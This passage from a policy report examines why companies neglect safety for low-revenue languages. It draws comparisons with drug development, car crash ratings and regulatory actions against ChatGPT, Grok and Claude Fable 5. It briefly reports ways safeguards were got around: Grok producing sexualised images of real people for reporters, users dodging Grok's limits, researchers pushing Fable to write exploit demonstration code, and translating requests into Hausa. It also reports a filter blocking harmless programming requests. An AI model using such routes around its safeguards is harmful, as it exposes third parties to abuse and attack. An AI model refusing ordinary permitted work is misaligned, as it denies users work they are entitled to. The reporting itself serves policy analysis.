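The interviews are more useful for understanding motives. A policy lead at an American company said that the team considered adapting enforcement to a particular language only during a crisis or under government pressure, which is close to what happened in Myanmar. Companies also said that the shortage of data made automated tools for these languages difficult and expensive to build. Yet local researchers had collected their own data and built their own tools, and many felt that the companies ignored them. In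 *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on the same four languages, and also concluded that weak investment in unprofitable markets was part of the problem, along with the shortage of data.

TikTok, by contrast, adapts some of its rules to local customs, which Elswah and colleagues link to its aim of building a strong user base in the Global South. For example, it lets Kenyans post about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, but removes such posts from Tanzania. This suggests that expected growth can lead a company to pay attention to local conditions before current revenue gives it reason to. But rules that follow local norms can also silence people who want to challenge those norms.

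JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, relies more on moderators than on software, and has them review posts from their own country. Elswah and colleagues report that its users are largely satisfied. JamiiForums depends on Swahili speakers, so it has good reason to serve them well. But it has only three million users, and its method might be too expensive for a platform with billions.

### Counting moderators by language

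Publishing the number of moderators for each language might shame companies into hiring more. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to report how many people they assign to moderation in each official language of the member states.

In its first such report, in autumn 2023, X (formerly Twitter) listed 81 moderators for German, two for Italian and one for Dutch. Low revenue per user can't explain those differences, since Italy and the Netherlands are both rich advertising markets. The number of speakers can't fully explain them either, since German has only roughly four times as many as Dutch. Legal pressure fits the numbers better, because a 2017 German law threatened social networks with fines of up to €50 million for failing to deal with illegal posts. Headcounts are only a rough guide, however, because software does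 much of the moderation and some moderators listed under English may read other languages.

Disclosure did not make X hire more moderators. The European Commission noted in May 2024 that X's next report showed almost 20 percent fewer moderators, and that they covered seven of the EU's 24 official languages, down from 11. X was cutting its staff heavily in this period, so other platforms may have responded better, but the law only requires platforms to report how many moderators they have and sets no minimum. Disclosure did help the Commission, which cited the drop when it demanded more information from X.

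This rule doesn't help people who speak other languages, even if they live in the EU. A platform must count its French-language moderators, but not those who can read the Tunisian Arabic that someone in Marseille writes to relatives. It also doesn't have to report on Burmese, Tamil or Quechua.

### Where AI models differ

Facebook has to keep paying to moderate Burmese posts for as long as people write them. Repairs to an AI model's English safeguards can carry over to Burmese without extra spending, so the outlook is less discouraging for AI than for social media.

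The other difference is that platforms host what people write, whereas a model produces its own answers. Facebook could point to the users who wrote the posts, and one person BSR interviewed said that "Facebook isn't the problem; the context is the problem." An AI company has less of an excuse when its own product gives the dangerous advice. But because posts are public, Reuters could collect more than 1,000 hateful ones from Myanmar, and activists could show them to Facebook and the press. Usually only one person sees a chatbot's bad answer in Burmese, so it would be much harder to create the kind of publicity that led Facebook to hire 99 reviewers.

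## Medicines and cars for buyers with little money

Facebook's history in Myanmar suggests that a company may neglect low-revenue users until outsiders make it act, but Facebook is only one company, and much of the evidence is leaked or incomplete. The drug and car industries are better documented. Regulators list every drug they approve, and anyone can buy a car and crash-test it. Governments and charities have also spent decades trying to get both industries to do more for neglected buyers, so we can see which remedies worked.

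### Few new drugs for the diseases of the poor

Malaria, tuberculosis and sleeping sickness mostly affect people who can't pay much for a cure. In *Drug development for neglected diseases* (2002), Trouiller and colleagues counted 1,393 drugs with new active ingredients brought to market between 1975 and 1999, of which only 16 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. The figure of 16 became famous and helped persuade governments and foundations to spend more, but it was probably too low. Cohen, Dibner and Wilson used the same method in *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases* (2010) and found 32.

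In *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000–11)*, Pedrique, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues (2013) repeated the count for the following 12 years, using a broader list of 49 diseases. In *Neglected diseases continue to require attention despite progress*, Julião (2019) reports a later count by two Brazilian researchers.

| Period | What they counted | Total | For neglected diseases | Share | Source |
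|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1999 | New chemical entities | 1,393 | 16 | 1.1% | Trouiller and colleagues |
| 1975–1999 | The same, recounted | 1,393 | 32 | 2.3% | Cohen and colleagues |
| 2000–2011 | New chemical entities | 336 | 4 | 1.2% | Pedrique and colleagues |
| 2000–2011 | All new products | 850 | 37 | 4.4% | Pedrique and colleagues |
| 2012–September 2018 | New drugs | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | Julião |

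Julião compares the 3.1 percent with the original 1.1 percent, nearly a threefold rise, but the two figures don't cover the same kinds of product. The 1.1 percent included only new chemical entities, while six of the eight recent products were biological products, new formulations, or old drugs with a new use. On the stricter measure, the share hardly changed between the first two periods, and if the recount is right, it fell.

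Neglected diseases accounted for about 11 percent of the world's disease burden, measured in years of healthy life lost to illness and early death. Cancer accounted for 5 percent, but 81 of the 336 new chemical entities were for cancer. For each year of healthy life lost, companies produced about 40 times as many new chemical entities for cancer as for neglected diseases.

Some of that difference may be due to more advanced science, since cancer research gets a great deal of public money. HIV is a better comparison for tuberculosis, because both are infections that do most of their damage in poor countries, but HIV also has many patients in rich countries. Companies developed 12 new chemical entities for HIV from 2000 to 2011 and none for tuberculosis. If they had developed them at the same rate per year of healthy life lost, there would have been seven for tuberculosis. HIV patients in Africa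 eventually benefited from drugs that companies had developed for Americans and Europeans. A similar spillover may have made chatbots safer in Bengali and Swahili.

### How drug companies respond to a bigger market

These counts don't prove that money is the reason. Tuberculosis may be harder to treat than HIV, and a good drug creates its own market, so high sales can be a result of new drugs as well as a cause. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn dealt with both problems by studying how the American population aged. As the large generation born after the Second World War grew older, the market for drugs that young people use shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people use grew, and no laboratory discovery had caused either change.

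For each of 33 categories of drugs, they calculated a potential market size,

M_ct = Σ u_ca · i_at,

where the sum runs over all age groups. Here u_ca is the share of its income that age group a spends on drugs in category c, and i_at is the group's total income in period t. They took the spending shares from household surveys in the late 1990s and kept them constant, so the market grows or shrinks only when the incomes of the age groups change. A popular new drug doesn't affect it.

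Suppose people under 30 spend 0.1 percent of their income on a category of drugs and people from 30 to 60 spend 0.3 percent. If each group earns $1 trillion, the potential market is $4 billion. If the younger group's income then falls to $0.9 trillion and the older group's rises to $1.1 trillion, the potential market grows by 5 percent to $4.2 billion, although each group still spends the same share of its income on the drugs.

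Acemoglu and Linn compared these changes with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1970 and 2000. They compared each category with itself at other times, so a disease that was always hard to treat could not distort the result. When the potential market grew by 1 percent, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4 percent.

That response seems implausibly large because potential market size understates how much sales changed. In a separate survey of doctors, actual use of drugs in a category grew by about 4 percent for every 1 percent of growth in its potential market, so the number of new drugs increased roughly in proportion to actual use. The researchers roughly calculated that one extra drug appeared for each additional $1.5 billion in sales over 15 years, which is plausible given that developing a drug cost around $800 million.

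The estimate fell from 3.8 to 1.8 percent, and was no longer statistically significant, when the researchers weighted categories equally instead of by spending. Leaving out antibiotics had a similar effect. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* later found a much weaker response, with new drugs increasing by less than half a percent for each 1 percent of growth in the market.

This disagreement matters for small markets. If development is proportional to revenue, a disease that brings in a hundredth as much money gets a hundredth as many new drugs. If a 1 percent larger market produces only half a percent more drugs, that disease gets a tenth as many. But both studies measured ordinary drug markets, and a very poor market may get nothing at all. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, the rate at which new drugs appear for disease j is, in simplified form,

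n_j = max(δ_j · π_j − r, 0),

where π_j is the yearly profit from owning the best drug, δ_j is the number of new drugs that a dollar of research produces, and r is the interest rate. A difficult disease has a low δ. If a new drug takes $800 million of research and the interest rate is 5 percent, no company will look for one that would earn less than $40 million a year.

Repairing a model's safeguards in one language costs far less than developing a drug, so the repair has to earn much less to justify its cost. In the earlier example, the repair cost $300,000. By the same formula, it would have to earn $15,000 a year, but it kept only $12,000.

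Acemoglu and Linn provide the strongest causal evidence that product development follows revenue, and no study of AI models offers evidence nearly as strong. Researchers could use a similar method to test whether models improve faster in languages whose speakers are becoming richer, because some populations gain income for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Rewards for treating rare diseases

A market can be small because the customers are poor or because there are few of them. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 addressed the shortage of customers by encouraging companies to develop drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. A company that develops one can get seven years without competition from copies of the drug for that disease, a tax credit that is now 25 percent of research and development costs, and an exemption from the FDA's review fee.

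Approvals of drugs for rare diseases rose sharply after 1983. The National Academies' *Rare Diseases and Orphan Products* (2010) counts 34 drugs approved between 1967 and 1983 that would have qualified as orphan drugs, or about two a year. *Trends, lag and characteristics of rare disease drug approval* counts 693 from 1983 to 2022, or 17 a year. Half of the FDA's 46 novel drugs in 2025 were for rare diseases (Eglovitch, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*).

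The Act wasn't the only cause, because scientists also sequenced the human genome in those years and learned to design drugs for particular mutations. Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, separated the Act's effect from other causes more carefully by studying new clinical trials for a large set of rare diseases. The Act led to a lasting increase in new trials for the more common of these diseases, but its effect was more limited for the rarest. Yin explains that a tax credit makes research cheaper but doesn't increase sales, so it has less effect where there is little revenue to earn.

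The results are also uneven. Fermaglich and Miller, who work at the FDA office that runs the programme, estimate in *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions* (2023) that only about 5 percent of rare diseases have an approved drug. Cancers account for 38 percent of the first approvals.

Malaria qualifies under the Act too, because few Americans have it. The FDA has granted orphan status to 28 malaria treatments, compared with 108 for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that mainly damages the lungs. Malaria is far more common worldwide, but American insurers pay for cystic fibrosis drugs, and one of them, ivacaftor, earned $463 million in the United States in 2014. The Act therefore did much more for small groups whose insurers could pay than for large groups of poor people. A similar reward for AI companies might help speakers of Icelandic more than speakers of Hausa.

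The benefits of a new drug do not automatically reach poorer countries. Regulators in China had approved only 201 of the 693 American orphan drugs by the end of 2022.

Critics of the Act object most often to prices. *Debates over orphan drug pricing* reports that American orphan drug costs rose 26-fold between 1998 and 2017. But high prices aren't limited to rare diseases. *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases* (Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe, 2017) examined cancer drugs the FDA approved from 2009 to 2015. The median monthly price was $8,701 for drugs without orphan status, $9,897 for orphan drugs aimed at a subset of a common disease, and $12,764 for other orphan drugs. The researchers concluded that American prices depend mainly on what manufacturers can charge.

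Critics also say that companies divide common diseases into rare ones to earn the reward. Herder (2017), in *What Is the Purpose of the Orphan Drug Act?*, calls this "salami slicing". About 5 percent of patients with the main type of lung cancer have a rearrangement in the *ALK* gene, and three drugs for them got orphan status. Of the 84 orphan drugs that Kesselheim and colleagues examined, 13 were for subsets like this. They took a median of 4.6 years from the first human trials to an application for approval, whereas ordinary cancer drugs spent a median of 6.9 years in trials. Companies later won approval to sell many of them for other uses.

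These subsets often reflect real medical distinctions, and patients with an *ALK* rearrangement did get drugs that work for them. The objection is that companies would probably have developed many of these drugs without a reward. Any reward for serving small languages would have the same weakness, because a company could collect it by testing its model in several dialects of German, where its safeguards already work, before spending anything on Igala.

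### Donors as customers

When patients are poor and numerous, somebody else has to pay. Donors can fund the research or promise in advance to buy the finished product, as they have for some vaccines. In 1999 the world spent less than $70 million on drug research for malaria, tuberculosis, sleeping sickness and leishmaniasis, a disease spread by sandflies. By 2007, spending on product development for almost the same group of diseases had reached $980 million. Cohen and colleagues found that partnerships between public bodies and private companies paid for 15 percent of new products for neglected diseases before 2000 and 46 percent from 2000 to 2009.

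New products increased much more slowly than funding. Using a broader definition of neglected diseases, Cohen and colleagues counted 46 new products in the 25 years before 2000 and 26 in the nine and a half years after, so the yearly rate rose by about half. But research begun after 2000 had often not had time to produce a drug, and the 2007 figure covers more than drugs. Malaria got 11 new products in the later period, while tuberculosis got none despite similar funding. This suggests that difficulty still matters a great deal even when there is money. A new type of tuberculosis drug, bedaquiline, arrived only in the following decade.

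The new treatment for sleeping sickness is the clearest case of a fix that patients' spending can't explain. The disease now has fewer than 1,000 reported cases a year, all in sub-Saharan Africa, and it kills almost everyone who goes untreated. This year the European Medicines Agency gave a positive opinion on acoziborole, which can cure the main form of the disease with a single oral dose (Kaiser, 2026, *Winning the endgame against sleeping sickness*).

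### A reward and a duty to test on children

Children are a small market for most medicines, and for a long time doctors gave them drugs that companies had tested only on adults. The United States has tried to change this both by rewarding companies that test drugs on children and by requiring such tests.

Since 1997, companies have been able to earn six more months of protection from generic competitors by carrying out studies on children that the FDA requests. The extra protection also covers sales to adults, which makes it so attractive. For a drug with annual sales of $1 billion, six months are worth up to $500 million in sales, so a company will gladly pay for a $10 million study. It won't pay for the same study of a drug with annual sales of $10 million, because six months are then worth at most $5 million, however badly children need the information. Drugs that already face generic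 competition have no protection left to extend.

The FDA tried to require testing as well, but a court ruled in 2002 that it lacked the authority. Congress gave it that authority the following year in the Pediatric Research Equity Act. A company seeking approval for a new drug must now usually test it on children too, if they get the disease it treats, even when the drug will never sell well. But the law allowed waivers for diseases that children don't get, so companies could skip children's tests for adult cancer drugs that might also have worked against childhood tumours. A change in 2020 closed much of that gap. The law also exempted most orphan drugs.

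Together, the reward and the duty have added information about children to the labels of hundreds of medicines. Some of the studies showed that doctors had been using the wrong dose, or that a drug didn't work in children at all. The reward worked best for drugs that adults bought in large quantities, while the duty also covered drugs with low sales. Neither depended on revenue from children's medicines. This makes them a promising model for AI, where companies could be required to test their safeguards for a low-revenue group as a condition of selling to everyone else.

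### Cars without airbags

In January 2014, Global NCAP, a British charity that supports independent crash testing worldwide, released its first results for India. It had tested the cheapest versions of five small cars that together made up about a fifth of India's new car sales. Global NCAP's *Crash Tests Show India’s Cars Are Unsafe* reports that all five got zero stars out of five for protecting adults in a frontal crash at 64 kilometres an hour. None had airbags as standard. The charity's chairman said they were 20 years behind the five-star standards common in Europe and North America.

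Autocar Professional reported that a Great Wall pick-up truck sold in South Africa also got zero stars, and that the crash test pushed one of its front wheels back almost as far as the driver's seat.

Volkswagen's Polo was one of the five Indian cars. Its body stayed stable in the crash, so airbags were the main thing missing. Volkswagen decided to stop selling the version without airbags in India, and asked Global NCAP to test one with two airbags. That car got four stars. The other manufacturers could also submit an improved car.

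Some of these cars would have been much harder to fix. In the Suzuki-Maruti Alto 800, the Tata Nano and the Hyundai i10, the body itself collapsed, and airbags would not have prevented serious injuries. Fixing that fault means designing a new car. Mahindra's Scorpio, a larger vehicle, got zero stars in 2016. Global NCAP judged the body of its redesigned successor, the Scorpio-N, to be stable. The Scorpio-N came with two airbags as standard, and Autocar Professional later listed it among India's safest cars.

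Many of the cars that India's factories made for export already met the United Nations' basic crash standard, so we can almost completely rule out technical difficulty as the reason the cars sold in India were so unsafe, at least for the industry as a whole. Manufacturers were saving money on each car, in a country where buyers had less to spend and the law did not require a crash test. Technical difficulty is harder to rule out when an AI model performs poorly in a language with little text.

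Car manufacturers have a serious argument that if airbags and a stronger body make the cheapest car too expensive, some families will keep riding a motorcycle, which is far more dangerous. Whether a safety rule saves lives therefore depends partly on how much it raises the price. The argument is weaker for AI, because a company doesn't have to pay again for fixing a model's failures in a language each time it gets another user.

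### Ratings, rules and richer buyers

Indian cars have become much safer since 2014. Global NCAP made its tests stricter in July 2022, and Autocar India's *Every Indian car tested by Global NCAP under new protocols* (2025) reports that more than half of the models tested since then got five stars. The improvement is too large to dismiss, although the tested cars may not be typical, since a manufacturer that expects a good result has more reason to ask for a test.

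The Polo is the best evidence that ratings had an effect of their own. Volkswagen withdrew the unsafe version when the results came out, more than three years before India planned to make crash tests compulsory and too quickly for rising incomes to be the reason. Kia later changed its Carens after a zero-star result, and the new version got three stars, according to Global NCAP. Other manufacturers did less. In 2016, Renault promised further safety updates to its Kwid after zero-star results, and Autoblog (2016) quoted Global NCAP's David Ward asking the company to show Indian customers the same commitment to safety as it had in Europe. Auto Express noted that no other manufacturer in that round had responded.

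Binding rules apply even to manufacturers that ignore bad ratings. India planned to require all new cars to pass a crash test from October 2017, and Ward later credited the government's standards with helping to eliminate new zero-star cars, according to Autocar Professional's *Latest Global NCAP tests reveal made-in-India cars can be made safer*. But the Maruti Suzuki S-Presso then got zero stars, although it was legal to sell. In the same round, Global NCAP gave other cars that met the legal minimum as many as three stars. The United Nations' basic test is run at 56 kilometres an hour, compared with 64 for Global NCAP's, and a car carries about 31 percent more energy at the higher speed. A legal minimum gets rid of the worst cars, but it gives manufacturers no reason to exceed it.

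Rising incomes are the hardest cause to isolate. Indians became much richer over the decade, and Autocar India says buyers now want safer cars. It also partly credits the first crash tests with starting India's interest in car safety, so some of that demand probably came from the ratings. Higher incomes also did not eliminate bad results. The Citroën eC3 got zero stars in 2024, partly because it lacked electronic stability control, which helps a driver avoid skidding. To measure the effect of income, researchers would need to compare India with countries that grew as fast but had neither public ratings nor a crash standard.

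### What AI companies would need

A crash test gives a clear result that a manufacturer can't easily dispute. The unsafe response rate could do the same for AI, and it costs much less to measure, because testers can send a model thousands of requests without destroying anything or asking the company's permission. But unlike a crash dummy, which records forces equally well in Delhi and Berlin, an AI judge is less reliable in Hausa than in English. To avoid the weaknesses of existing tests, a rating would have to use fresh questions, include harmless ones, and cover local dangers such as rat poison. It would also have to be as easy to understand as a star rating.

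Even a good rating might do little unless somebody pays for the fix or requires it. American insurers paid for rare disease drugs, donors paid for sleeping sickness drugs, and a law made testing on children part of getting a drug approved. Hausa speakers have no insurer to pay for better answers. The testing law is probably the closest precedent, but it works because a company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. A chatbot can usually reach users in Nigeria without any regulator checking its Hausa first.

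A country that imposed such a duty would also need to be a market that companies wanted to keep. Volkswagen had good reason to fit airbags in India, where it hoped to sell cars for decades. India could probably make similar demands of OpenAI, since it is one of ChatGPT's largest markets by number of users. If Niger required safety tests in Hausa, a company might find it cheaper to block users there, leaving them with no chatbot instead of an unsafe one. Nigeria has a much larger population and would be in a stronger position. A carmaker can add airbags only to the cars it sells in India, but AI companies usually offer the same model in Nigeria and Niger, so if Nigeria succeeded, Hausa speakers in Niger would probably get the safer model too.

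## What laws and regulators have made AI companies fix

Italy shut out ChatGPT in 2023, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, and a US order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable to everyone that June. The dates are well documented, so we can see what each company changed under threat of losing access to a country, and who benefited.

### Italy and ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of users in Italy, and the company suspended the service there. PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising, reports that the Garante also objected to the lack of age checks and to OpenAI's legal grounds for training on personal data.

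The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the conditions for ChatGPT's return to Italy. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, ask users their age, and offer a way to correct false statements ChatGPT made about someone. By September 30, it also had to verify ages and keep out children under 13 and teenagers without a parent's consent. ChatGPT came back on April 28, 29 days after the order. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI also gave some of the new information to users outside Europe, so the order helped a few people whose own governments had not acted.

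Most of the early changes were easy because they didn't require changing the model. Adding a web page and a form is much easier than stopping a model from inventing facts about real people, and the Garante let OpenAI erase inaccurate data if correcting it was technically impossible. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the Garante's order with producing an age verification system within weeks. But the conditions for reopening required only that users state their age, and children can easily lie about that.

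The fine that followed had much less effect than the suspension, which had changed OpenAI's product in a month. In November 2024 the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million, partly for failing to set up age verification (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). OpenAI had acquired a recognised European base in Ireland nine months before the fine, which made Ireland's regulator responsible. The Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether the charges were true, so the case cost OpenAI little besides legal expenses.

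OpenAI had been selling subscriptions for only two months when Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, acted, so it can't have been earning much there. But authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany opened their own investigations that spring under the same privacy law. By satisfying the Garante, OpenAI was also protecting its access to the rest of the European Union. A country of Italy's size whose privacy law applied nowhere else would have had less leverage.

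### Which Grok users lost the image tool first

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X used Grok to undress real people in photographs. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. This is third-party harm, because the people in the photographs did not have to use Grok or X.

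Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain itself, RTTNews reports. On January 9, users on X began receiving messages from Grok that they needed a subscription to create or edit images, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Grok's maker, xAI, argued that it could hold subscribers accountable for abuse. But the change kept the tool available to paying customers and gave everyone else a reason to subscribe. The restriction was also easy to avoid. Free users could still edit pictures on X's desktop site or by holding a finger on an image in the app, TechSpot (2026) noted, and the separate Grok app had not changed.

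Fortune (2026) reported that Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia blocked it on January 11. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12, and California announced one on January 14. Late that day, X introduced limits that also applied to subscribers, who had been exempt for five days.

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes two parts of the new policy. Grok's account on X would refuse worldwide to edit photographs of real people so that they appear in revealing clothing. But X would stop users from generating new images of real people in such clothing only where those images were illegal, as in Britain. The second part fits legal pressure much better than revenue, because it depends on a country's laws and not on what its users pay. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reports that a free account in California,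 one of the richest places in the world, could still generate images of people in bikinis the next day.

The limits didn't work well at first. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and asked Grok to undress or sexualise them. It complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. In 17 cases the reporters had told it that the pictures would be used to humiliate the person. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that X had announced curbs on Grok's public output. X had dealt with the publicly visible images first, and the chatbot still made such images in private conversations.

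Malaysia restored access to Grok in late January, as The Jakarta Post (2026) reported, and Indonesia began to do so on February 1. X had sent Indonesia a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, restrictions on some features and a procedure for handling incidents. ANTARA, Indonesia's national news agency, quotes an official who promised to keep checking these measures and to block Grok again if X failed to carry them out. None of the measures ANTARA lists tests whether the safeguards recognise requests in Indonesian.

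It's hard to tell how much Indonesia achieved, because Britain and California were also pressing X that week. But Indonesia acted before either opened a formal investigation, and without a new AI law. A government can block a chatbot even if its population isn't rich. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had already blocked websites over issues such as pornography and gambling, so they had the legal and technical means to act quickly (Trajano, 2026, *Grok*).

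Richer regulators have taken longer to finish their investigations. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) was still open in October. During the investigation, Ofcom found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed this immediately. The European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act on January 26 and had not decided it by December 3. Vergnolle points out that X had published three annual risk reports under that law without once assessing Grok. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

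### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On June 12, 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to the model, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut the model down for everyone. This also stopped sales of Fable in the United States, where Anthropic makes about two thirds of its total sales.

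The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards. Their method made the model point out weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter on the behaviour in Amazon's report, and the filter now blocks that technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the order on June 30, and customers got the model back on July 1.

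The new filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, although many users had already complained that Anthropic's filters were too strict. The legal threat mattered more to Anthropic than complaints from people who paid well, so it made the product worse for programmers in order to sell it at all. Programmers waited until September for the looser filter described earlier.

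It is unclear whether the repair made anyone safer. Anthropic tested other models and found that all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the fault look minor, but it also reports that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a standard that another company could not test its own model against.

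Anthropic is now drafting a clearer standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each way around a model's safeguards on four criteria: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes, and how easily others could find it. Translating a request into Hausa would score high on the last two, since anybody can do it in seconds. If the model gave useful help with an attack in response, the company would have to treat the weakness as serious even if Hausa speakers paid it nothing. But like the tests that the Frontier Model Forum recommends, the criteria measure only danger from attackers.

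### What the laws require about languages

Orders like these address faults that somebody has already found. Laws could also make companies look for faults in advance, in every language they offer a model in. The main AI laws and guidelines call for much less than this.

| Rule | Status | Closest it comes to a language test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025 | Tests using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" |
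| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Data suited to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In effect since January 2026 | Companies must publish "the languages supported by the frontier model" |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In effect since January 2026 | Risk assessment, with no language specified |
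| India's AI governance guidelines | Voluntary, published in November 2025 | No binding duty |

The EU has 24 official languages, but the AI Act does not require a company to test a general-purpose model's safeguards in each of them. The voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act concentrates on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. A company might test in Hungarian to see whether attackers could use the language to get around the safeguards, but it has no specific duty to check whether the model gives safe medical advice in Hungarian.

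The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, come closer. These systems' training and test data must take account of where and in what circumstances people will use them, so a company that sells a hiring tool for use in Finland would find it hard to justify testing it only in English. But an ordinary chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, also postponed these rules to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

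Of these laws, only California's requires large developers to list the languages their models support, but the list doesn't show how safe a model is in each language. A company could also leave Hausa off the list even if its model answers in Hausa. The law's safety duties concern catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fault in the economic theory chapter's worked example, which harms 600 people a year, one at a time, would not meet this definition.

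South Korea makes developers of the largest models identify and reduce risks, and foreign companies with enough sales or users there must appoint a local representative. Having a representative should make it easier for Korean officials to raise a fault in Korean, but it doesn't oblige a company to look for such faults. India has chosen guidelines without penalties, and one of their principles is "Innovation over Restraint".

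A ban on a particular result avoids the problem of choosing test languages. The Digital Omnibus also added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which took effect on December 2, 2026. The ban applies to the image, however the request is worded, so a company that blocked such requests only in English would presumably still be breaking the law. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the new ban, because regulators have yet to enforce the rules they had when the Grok scandal began. Even though the ban covers every language, it will be of little use unless regulators test AI tools in more than one.

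### Suing on behalf of children

Courts can protect people who bring a company no income, and children are the clearest example. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on October 14. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it knew or should have known otherwise. According to the complaints, the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped some users with suicide or violence or did too little to discourage them. OpenAI says that its protections for different ages lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on rules for all companies.

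OpenAI introduced its main protections for minors before the states sued. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian boy who had died by suicide sued the company, and the next month it introduced parental controls. In January 2026 it began estimating which users were under 18 so it could give them a more restricted version. This sequence suggests that legal pressure and publicity mattered more than revenue, since few teenagers pay for a subscription, although their parents may.

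These protections probably don't all work equally well outside English. Parents can limit the hours when a child may use ChatGPT, whatever language the child uses. OpenAI's age estimates rely partly on signals such as the time of day when someone is active, which should also work in other languages. But the parental controls can alert a parent that a child seems to be at risk of self-harm only if the system recognises distress in what the child writes. Unless OpenAI publishes how often the system recognises distress in each language, a parent in northern Nigeria can't know whether the absence of an alert means that the child is not at risk.

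How much such lawsuits help speakers of small languages may depend on the standard courts apply. Vergnolle cites a complaint that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails". If a court judges a company by what its competitors do, and those competitors test refusals in only a few well-supported languages, the company can neglect the rest and still meet the standard. The threat of a lawsuit would then push the most careless companies to match their competitors, but it would not push the industry to test in languages such as Igbo.

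But some speakers of low-resource languages live in rich states with active attorneys general. Florida has a large Haitian community, and its attorney general can sue over harm to a child whether the child uses ChatGPT in Haitian Creole or in English. If a lawsuit led OpenAI to improve its safeguards in Haitian Creole, people in Haiti would probably benefit too, because they use the same model. This would be a fairly cheap way to protect people in a country whose own government has little power over American companies.

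### How much a small country can demand

A government's threat to block a chatbot can put more revenue at risk than users' threats to leave it. In the worked example, 600,000 users brought in $1.2 million a year, and a $300,000 repair kept only $12,000 of that. If those users all live in one country and its government threatens to block the chatbot, the company stands to lose the whole $1.2 million, including the revenue from users who would have stayed without the repair.

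The strength of that threat depends on how much profit the company would lose. If each user costs $1.50 a year to serve and brings in $2, a block would cost the company $300,000 a year, and the repair would pay for itself in twelve months. If each user costs $2.50, the company loses $300,000 a year on them, so a block would save it money unless it expected these users to become profitable later. Companies may lose money on many free chatbot users, and might be glad to stop serving them if their governments threatened a block.

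Companies sometimes leave a country or let its government shut them out. Cross-Border Data Forum describes DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, as effectively excluded from Italy because it would not engage with European privacy law. If Italy, a rich country of nearly 60 million people, could not make DeepSeek comply, many poorer countries would have little hope of doing so. Large fines don't solve this problem. In Britain, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, which works because X wants to stay there. In a country that brings in 0.1 percent of a company's revenue, the same fine could equal a hundred years of the company's revenue there, so leaving would be the safest response.

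Countries can gain leverage over a company by acting together. Suppose each user in the example costs $1.90 to serve, so that the country is worth $60,000 a year to the company. Five such countries are worth $300,000 a year, and a single repair that satisfies all of them would pay for itself in a year. Trajano recommends a similar approach for Southeast Asia, where separate bans could leave people exposed in the country with the weakest requirements. The Italian case supports this, since OpenAI faced one privacy law across the EU.

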